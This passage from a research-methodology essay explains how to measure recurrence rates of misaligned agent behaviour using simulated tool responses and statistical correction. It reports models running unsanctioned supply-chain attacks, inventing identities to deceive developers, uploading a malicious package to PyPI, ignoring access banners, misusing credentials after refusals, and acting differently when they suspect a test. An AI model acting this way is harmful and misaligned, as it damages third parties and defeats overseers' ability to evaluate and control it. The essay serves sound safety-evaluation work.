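Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. Language models wrote every tool response, using a version of the testing software Petri. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident.

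Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12% (95% interval 9.5% to 15.2%). It wrote malicious contributions to a simulated open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made legitimate contributions first to gain their trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

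Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the 12% would overstate how often it would attack real ones. The effect of clearer instructions shows that Astra was not simply ignoring the rules because it thought nothing was real. But suspicion could still have affected its behavior, since a model that suspects a test might follow an explicit rule because it thinks the rule is what is being tested.

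Astra's attempts to get permission raise a similar difficulty. It often tried to ask the user before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it recognized in its reasoning that they were automated. A real person might have told it to stop, so the lack of a human reply could have raised the rate even if Astra had never suspected a test.

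AISI's later report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, found that Astra carried out such attacks more often than Sol and GPT-5.5. To see what the model would attempt, AISI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives a rate more than twice the 12% in OpenAI's system card. Changing the instructions alone had reduced the earlier rate by a factor of thirty, so a different mix of scenarios could easily explain the increase. Neither figure shows how often Astra would attack a real project.

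AISI did not dismiss the result as a product of the suspicion that the environment was simulated, because models in earlier incidents had called real systems simulated before attacking them. In AISI's own incident in July, agents acted against real people and organizations during testing. AISI calls it uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real people, in a passage from its technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident.

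### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic's September assessment covers the opposite error. Its models were told they had no internet access during hacking exercises, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated.

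Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from that run without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It discounted evidence during the task that it could recognize as real in isolation. The instructions probably encouraged this, and its training may have too, since much of it takes place in simulated environments. If an agent's suspicion comes from its instructions or training, more realistic tool responses may do little to reduce it.

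Anthropic then edited the transcripts and restarted the models to see whether evidence about the environment changed their behavior. The results differed greatly between models.

Evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. Adding this evidence just before the model committed to uploading the package raised from about 11% to 88% the share of restarts in which it said the target might be real. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of restarts, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route to upload the package. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of restarts.

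Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited restarts and 67% of restarts with added evidence that the company was real. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, with the model's actions mostly limited to reading data. A firm message from the operator reduced it to zero. For this model and situation, an error in the simulated permissions would bias the measured rate much more than a response that looked slightly fake.

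An internal research model, which stopped its attack in the original run but in only 5.5% of restarts, was far more sensitive to whether its target seemed real. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. Starting its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised the stopping rate to 100%, while a statement that it was simulated lowered the rate to zero. Even a neutral opening raised it to 14%, so part of the effect may come simply from inserting text.

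This model's sensitivity could have affected the 5.5% figure, because a Claude model wrote the tool responses when Anthropic continued a restart for more than one action. If those responses looked less real than the originals, they could have made the model less likely to stop. The low rate would then partly reflect a poor simulation, and the original decision to stop would have been less of a fluke than it appears. Anthropic acknowledges that simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the environment and may lead to unrepresentative behavior.

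Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The software directing the simulation tries to elicit misbehavior, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic suggests that messages from the simulated people may have revealed this, because they read like text written by a language model.

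In all of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. In 76% of them it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it encountered were bots or actors. If Anthropic had discarded every run with such a statement to remove the effect of suspicion, it would have measured a severe harm rate of zero for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 made the same kind of statement in the real incident while uploading a malicious package, so researchers who restart from that incident need to reproduce the mistaken belief too.

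## Choosing a response source for each call and correcting the estimate

Each of the four response sources is reliable for only some calls, so researchers can reduce the bias in a recurrence rate by choosing a source for each call. To find out how much bias is left, they can test the simulation on runs whose real outcomes they know. If they can also run part of the sample in the real environment, they can correct the estimate.

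Simulators that mix sources already exist. *PhGPO* (2026), which trains agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, uses one that can either replay stored outputs or have a language model write new ones. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) divides replay from simulation in a more principled way, replaying the recorded outside inputs and simulating only what depends on the decisions under test (a different capacity plan, for example). The method works if those decisions don't affect the outside inputs and the simulated part responds accurately enough. For a forked agent, anything a continuation hasn't affected should stay as it was in the log.

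### Routing each call

Before the first continuation, researchers list what each tool reads and what it can change. In the notification case, the administration interface reads the account's permissions and the list of senders, and an approved access request changes the permissions. During a continuation, the software keeps a list of everything that now differs from the logged run. The list includes changes that the original agent made and the continuation skipped. For each call, the software follows these steps:

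1. Look for the call in the recording. If it matches an entry, and nothing that the response depends on differs from the logged run, return the recorded response. If the call also changes local files, run it in the restored machine too, so that later commands find the changes.
2. If there is no valid recording and the call stays inside the agent's machine, run it in the restored copy.
3. If the call asks for a remote fact that hasn't changed since the day of the log, look it up through read-only access.
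4. Otherwise, have a language model write the response. Its prompt contains the tool's documentation, similar real responses and the list of differences, but doesn't mention the behavior under study.
5. If the call changed anything, or would have done so in reality, add the change to the list of differences.
6. Tag the response with its source.

A local program may contact a remote service while it runs. The software then intercepts that request and starts again at step 1.

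If researchers aren't sure what a response depends on, they should assume the response has changed. The agent will then receive more generated responses, but researchers can count them by their tags.

Suppose a continuation from step 22 of the notification run looks in the deployment folder and then decides to ask for access:

| Call | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List the deployment folder | Recording | The original agent made the same call, and nothing has changed |
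| Search the code for the interface's owner | Restored machine | The search is new but only reads local files |
| Open the wiki page about the interface | Read-only access | The wiki keeps old versions, so the software can retrieve the one from that day |
| File an access request | Language model | A real request would have real consequences |
| Ask for the list of senders again | Language model | The call matches the refusal at step 21, but the account now has permission |

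For the last call, the software can supply the recorded list that the original agent obtained at step 24, so the language model doesn't have to invent one. The software can do this without showing how the original agent got the list.

The approval of the access request is the weakest response here, because neither the log nor the routing can show whether the request would be approved. Researchers should therefore run some continuations with an approval and others with a refusal.

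Williams and colleagues used much the same materials but gave them all to a language model, which wrote every response. A language model may detect a dependency that the researchers forgot to list. But it can alter a real result while copying it, whereas fixed rules return real outputs unchanged. It may also combine several sources in one response, which makes the tags less useful. A reasonable compromise is to let a language model flag matches that may be outdated but not rewrite valid ones.

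### How each source tends to bias the rate

The likely direction of the bias depends on the behavior. The table applies to workarounds, such as using the token, in forks of a run that contained a workaround.

| Source | What it gets right | Main error | Likely effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Logged calls, as long as nothing they depend on has changed | No responses for new routes, and outdated responses after a change | Usually too high, because legitimate alternatives fail or researchers drop the runs that try them |
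| Restored machine | Any command that stays inside the machine | Missing remote services and people | Often too high, because requests for help fail; too low if the agent decides the service is down and stops |
| Live service | Real data and rules, including for new calls | Changes since the day of the log, and traces of earlier runs | Either direction; often too high if the agent finds earlier workarounds |
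| Language model | A plausible response to any call | Invented successes, missing faults and hints | Usually too low, because the agent meets fewer obstacles; too high if the prompt reveals how the log ended |

For a behavior that depends on a call succeeding, such as sending data to an outside address, several of these directions reverse.

Mixing sources does not guarantee that their errors cancel. Even if the restored machine answers most calls correctly and the language model answers only the messages to colleagues, the estimate can be far too low when every simulated colleague is unusually helpful.

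### Same-model resampling

The main check on a simulated environment is same-model resampling. Researchers restart the model that produced the logs, answer its calls with the simulation, and compare the simulated rate with the real rate in those logs. The model's settings and the grader must stay the same.

For this check, researchers need many logs and a rule for choosing forks that ignores what happened next. A single notable run provides only one real outcome, which they selected because it was unusual. In the notification case, they could collect every log in which an internal service refused a request and fork each one right after the refusal. They should leave out the notification run, since it prompted the study.

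Suppose they find 600 such logs, and in 48 of them (8%) the agent went on to use a credential without permission. If it does so in only 5% of simulated continuations, the simulation understates the rate of these workarounds by more than a third. This error is an average over many situations, so the error at the notification fork could be larger or smaller.

The check needs about 47 occurrences in the real sample and another 47 in the simulated one to distinguish a 1.5-fold error from chance at the usual 5% level. For a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of runs, that means about 47,000 runs of each kind.

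The simulator should also not see how each original run ended, because it would tend to reproduce the logged outcomes and make the check's results misleadingly good.

### The two parts of OpenAI's forecast error

Williams and colleagues used same-model resampling to find out why their forecasts for ordinary chat traffic were wrong. Before its release, GPT-5.4 had no conversations of its own to restart, so they had it continue conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2. Once they had GPT-5.4's own conversations, they could separate two sources of error.

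Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the simulated rate of a behavior when model $X$ continues conversations from model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the real rate for model $X$. The ratio of forecast to reality is then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}.$$

The fraction $r(5.4\to5.4)/r(5.4)$ isolates the environment fidelity error by comparing GPT-5.4 in simulation with GPT-5.4 in production, on its own conversations in both cases. The fraction $r(5.4\to5.2)/r(5.4\to5.4)$ isolates the prefix error by keeping the model and the simulation the same and changing only the conversations. The prefix is the part of a conversation before the new response.

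If the simulated environment halves the rate and the older conversations multiply it by 1.8, the two large errors mostly cancel, and the forecast is only 10% too low.

OpenAI expresses each error as a factor of at least 1, so a forecast that is twice the real rate and one that is half of it both count as 2×. It reports a median error of 1.5× across its forecasts. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times as large.

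The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of behavior. Six of them show how much the accuracy varied, in occurrences per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
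| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Assisting or praising extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that misstated tool results would become about three times as common. Its largest error was on calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator instead of doing a real search), which it underestimated by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a better forecast.

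That simple assumption is a useful baseline for any simulation. The simulation beat it on 11 of 20 behaviors but was no better on average. Among the 11 behaviors whose real rate had changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer than the baseline on 8. It was therefore most useful for the behaviors that had changed, which developers most need to know about before a release.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. But Williams and colleagues mainly suspect their sampling software, which has since been corrected, so the figures don't isolate the effect of wrong tool responses.

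Researchers could separate the effect of wrong tool responses from that of the sampling software by running the same-model check once on turns without tool calls and once on turns with them. Suppose the simulated rate is 10% too low without tools and 40% too low with them. If the sampling software affects both groups equally, wrong tool responses account for a further reduction of about a third, because 0.6 divided by 0.9 is 0.67. The two groups involve different tasks, so researchers should look at several behaviors before relying on this comparison.

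Later results suggest that correcting the software did not fully solve the problem. In its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI repeated the same-model check with GPT-5.5 after substantial changes to its simulation. The median environment error was 1.5×, and several errors were too large to plausibly be due to chance. This check again covered chat traffic, so OpenAI's same-model test on coding work, where the real and simulated rates roughly agreed, is more relevant to agents that use many tools.

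### New situations and new models

Researchers who fork one log avoid prefix error as long as they draw conclusions only about the situation it records, because every continuation starts from the real record. Prefix error appears when they use old logs to predict what an agent will do in future work.

The error can be large for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent models continue public conversations from 2023 and 2024. For ordinary chat, the resulting rates of misaligned behavior were a rough but useful guide to current rates. For the six behaviors most closely connected to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The old conversations contain little tool use, so they rarely create situations where these behaviors arise.

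Comparing two models in the same simulation removes some of the environment error. For its April report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 continue the same coding logs, and it presented the results as relative tendencies, not as predictions of real rates. In July, the same kind of comparison indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real coding work inside the company, which is evidence that the comparison was informative despite the simulated tools.

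If the older model's real rate is known, researchers can also adjust the newer model's estimate:

$$\hat r(\text{new}) = r_{\text{sim}}(\text{new}) \times \frac{r(\text{old})}{r_{\text{sim}}(\text{old})}.$$

In the example with 600 refusals, the older model's real rate was 8% and its simulated rate 5%. If a newer model has a simulated rate of 3%, its adjusted rate is 4.8%. This assumes that the simulation hides the same share of both models' workarounds.

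If the simulation instead adds or removes a fixed number of occurrences, researchers should adjust by the difference. Adding the missing 3 percentage points gives 6% for the newer model. Researchers should read some of the runs before choosing between 4.8% and 6%, because the right choice depends on what the simulation gets wrong. Neither adjustment works if the newer model reacts differently to the simulation, for instance because it recognizes invented responses more often.

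### Correcting the rate with real runs

Running some forks in the real environment allows a more direct correction. Researchers simulate every fork in a large sample and pick a random subset to run for real as well. They then add the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the subset to the overall simulated rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right).$$

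Here $f$ is the simulated outcome of a fork, $Y$ is its real outcome, $N$ is the number of forks in the whole sample, and $n$ is the number in the subset. An outcome is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the behavior occurs in 6% of all simulated runs. In the subset, it occurs in 10% of the real runs and 6% of the simulated ones. The correction is 4 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 10%.

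In this case, the researchers could have reported the real rate in the subset and ignored the simulation. The simulation matters when the subset is unrepresentative. If 8% of the subset's simulated runs had shown the behavior, compared with 6% in the whole sample, then the subset probably contained more tempting situations than average. The corrected rate would be 6% + (10% − 8%) = 8%, lower than the subset's real rate of 10%.

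Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for cases where predicting an outcome with a model takes much less effort than measuring it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the method to robots, notes that the corrected estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the subset is random. This is because the simulated terms cancel on average, leaving only the real rate.

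*PERRY* (2025), which estimates how well a decision rule would perform, also describes this structure as a model's estimate plus a correction for its errors. Doubly robust evaluation, an older and closely related method, usually corrects the model with logged runs from a different agent, weighted by how much more likely the new agent was to take the same actions. The estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right. Gonuguntla explains that these weights become useless for long agent runs. Researchers who choose the real subset themselves avoid this problem because they know the probability of choosing each fork.

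### When simulated runs add precision

An unbiased correction can still make the estimate less precise. When the number of simulated runs is very large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the differences in the subset. Their variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-f) = \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f,$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If $\rho$ is zero, the correction adds the simulation's noise to the real runs' noise.

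Researchers can avoid this loss by multiplying every simulated outcome by a coefficient estimated from the subset. The coefficient is close to zero when the correlation is, so a useless simulation has little influence. For a subset of 200 forks with a real rate of 10% and a simulated rate of 6%, the 95% margins of error are:

| Correlation | Real runs alone | Simple correction | Correction with coefficient |
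|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±4.2 points | ±5.3 points | ±4.2 points |
| 0.4 | ±4.2 points | ±4.1 points | ±3.8 points |
| 0.7 | ±4.2 points | ±3.0 points | ±3.0 points |

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the method reduces the number of real runs needed by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, so a correlation of $\rho = 0.7$ roughly halves that number.

Independent continuations of one fork have a correlation of zero. Suppose researchers run the notification fork 100 times for real and 100 times in simulation, then pair the runs by number. Every pair starts from the same situation, so only chance determines which real runs and which simulated runs show the behavior. Knowing that simulated run 7 used the token doesn't help predict whether real run 7 did. For a single fork, researchers should therefore simply report the real rate if they have enough real runs.

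Real and simulated outcomes can be correlated across forks because some situations are more tempting than others in both environments. Suppose a fifth of the forks are tempting. At those forks, the agent misuses a credential in 45% of real runs and 27% of simulated ones. At the other forks, it does so in 1.25% of real runs and 0.75% of simulated ones. The overall rates are again 10% and 6%.

With one real and one simulated run per fork, the correlation is only 0.26, which would save about 7% of the real runs. Averaging twenty simulated runs per fork raises the correlation to 0.53 and the saving to 28%. Even unlimited simulation would save no more than 34%, because chance still affects each real run.

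In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) found savings of a similar size. They tested robot arms that pick up objects, using up to 60 real trials paired with simulated ones, plus hundreds of further simulations. To raise the correlation, they averaged many simulated trials for each real starting position and used the same random seeds in both settings.

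For one control program, the correlation was 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. For another, it was 0.59, and the method saved over 20%. At three starting positions where the second program performed well, the simulation could not predict the remaining small differences, so the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved nothing. More simulation doesn't help in such a case. Even with a correlation of 0.59, the gains leveled off after about 500 additional simulated trials.

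Researchers could also use the same random seeds for a real and a simulated continuation of one agent run. This might create some correlation between the two continuations within a single fork, but the correlation would probably fade once they received differently worded responses.

### Mistakes that spoil the correction

The real runs must represent the environment whose rate researchers want to know. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024), which estimates program effects from satellite and similar data, shows that this kind of correction can be arbitrarily biased when its real data come from a different population or time. If researchers run their subset on a company's live services six weeks after the logs were recorded, the correction moves the estimate toward the rate under conditions at the time of those runs.

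Logs chosen without regard to their outcomes avoid this problem, because the original runs took place under the right conditions. Each log provides a real outcome for its fork, so researchers don't need to run anything again. Same-model resampling uses these same logs, and they work only for the model that produced them. For a different model, researchers should run the real subset as soon after the logs as possible, or in a test environment they have compared with the real one. They can stop each run when the model writes a harmful request, before anything executes it.

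The subset must also be random, or researchers must weight it correctly, for example when they do most real runs on the forks where the simulation seems least reliable. Suppose 200 of 1,000 forks contain a refusal, and researchers run 100 of those and 40 of the other 800 for real. The real rate exceeds the simulated one by 20 percentage points after a refusal, and the two are equal elsewhere. Averaging the differences over all 140 real runs gives 14.3 points, which would raise a simulated rate of 6% to 20.3%. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 forks gives 4 points and the correct rate of 10%.

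Another mistake is to use the same real runs to improve the simulator and to correct the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that a model's errors look too small on data it has learned from, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. The same applies when researchers adjust the simulator's prompt until its outcomes match those runs. They should set aside some real runs for tuning and use different ones for the correction.

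Many continuations of the same fork also aren't independent data. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* describes grouped data as a case the theory doesn't yet fully cover. A simple approach is to average the outcomes at each fork and treat each fork as one observation. The usual formulas are unreliable with fewer than about 20 real observations, so 20 continuations of one fork would not be enough.

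Estimates for rare behaviors are the hardest to correct. If a behavior's real rate is 0.1%, a subset of 200 real runs will usually contain zero occurrences, a result consistent with any rate up to about 1.9%. For these behaviors, same-model resampling on a large collection of existing logs is more practical than running new forks for real.

### What to report

Researchers who report a recurrence rate should give enough detail for readers to judge how much it depends on the response sources. The basic facts are the fork point, the date and conditions that the environment represents, the number of continuations, the time limit, and the rule for labeling the behavior. Researchers should also state the share of responses that were generated, the share of runs they lost, and the rate under at least two response sources.

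A count of generated responses can be misleading without a count of the continuations they affected. Suppose a language model wrote 15% of the responses across 200 continuations. If those responses were concentrated in a few long continuations, most outcomes depended only on recordings and the restored machine. But if nearly every continuation received one just before the agent decided whether to use the token, the estimate depends heavily on the language model. Researchers should also report how many continuations received a generated response before their outcome was settled, and how many of those showed the behavior.

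Lost runs include those that ended because a recording was missing, those whose machine could not be restored, and any that researchers removed because the agent suspected a test. Researchers should report why each run was lost and how low or high the behavior's rate would be if none or all of the lost runs had shown it. If they also dropped whole logs because they could not rebuild the environment, they should report the number of those logs separately.

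OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairly good example of how to report results. It gives the number of matched tasks, the number of severe flags for each model, the judge's win rate, and the result with and without runs in which the model mentioned a test. OpenAI used only tasks whose workspace it could recover, but it doesn't report how many tasks it excluded or what share of responses came from running code. Both figures would help readers judge the simulated tools.

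Researchers should also save the version of the simulation that produced a forecast. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because its simulation had changed so much by the time real data were available. With a saved version, researchers can rerun the same simulation on the new data, so changes to the simulation don't affect the comparison.

For the notification case, a report might state that 52 of 200 continuations (26%, 95% confidence interval 20% to 32%) used the token under the routing procedure. It might add that the rate was 37% when messages to the interface's owner returned an error, and 21% when a simulated owner always replied within minutes. The confidence interval does not account for most of this difference, which comes from how the owner responds.

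The two sources should have different weaknesses. A cassette that returns errors and a restored machine without network access might both give 37% only because neither lets the agent reach the owner. Comparing a source that probably makes the rate too high with one that probably makes it too low is more useful. If the rates are close, wrong tool responses are less likely to have changed the estimate much.
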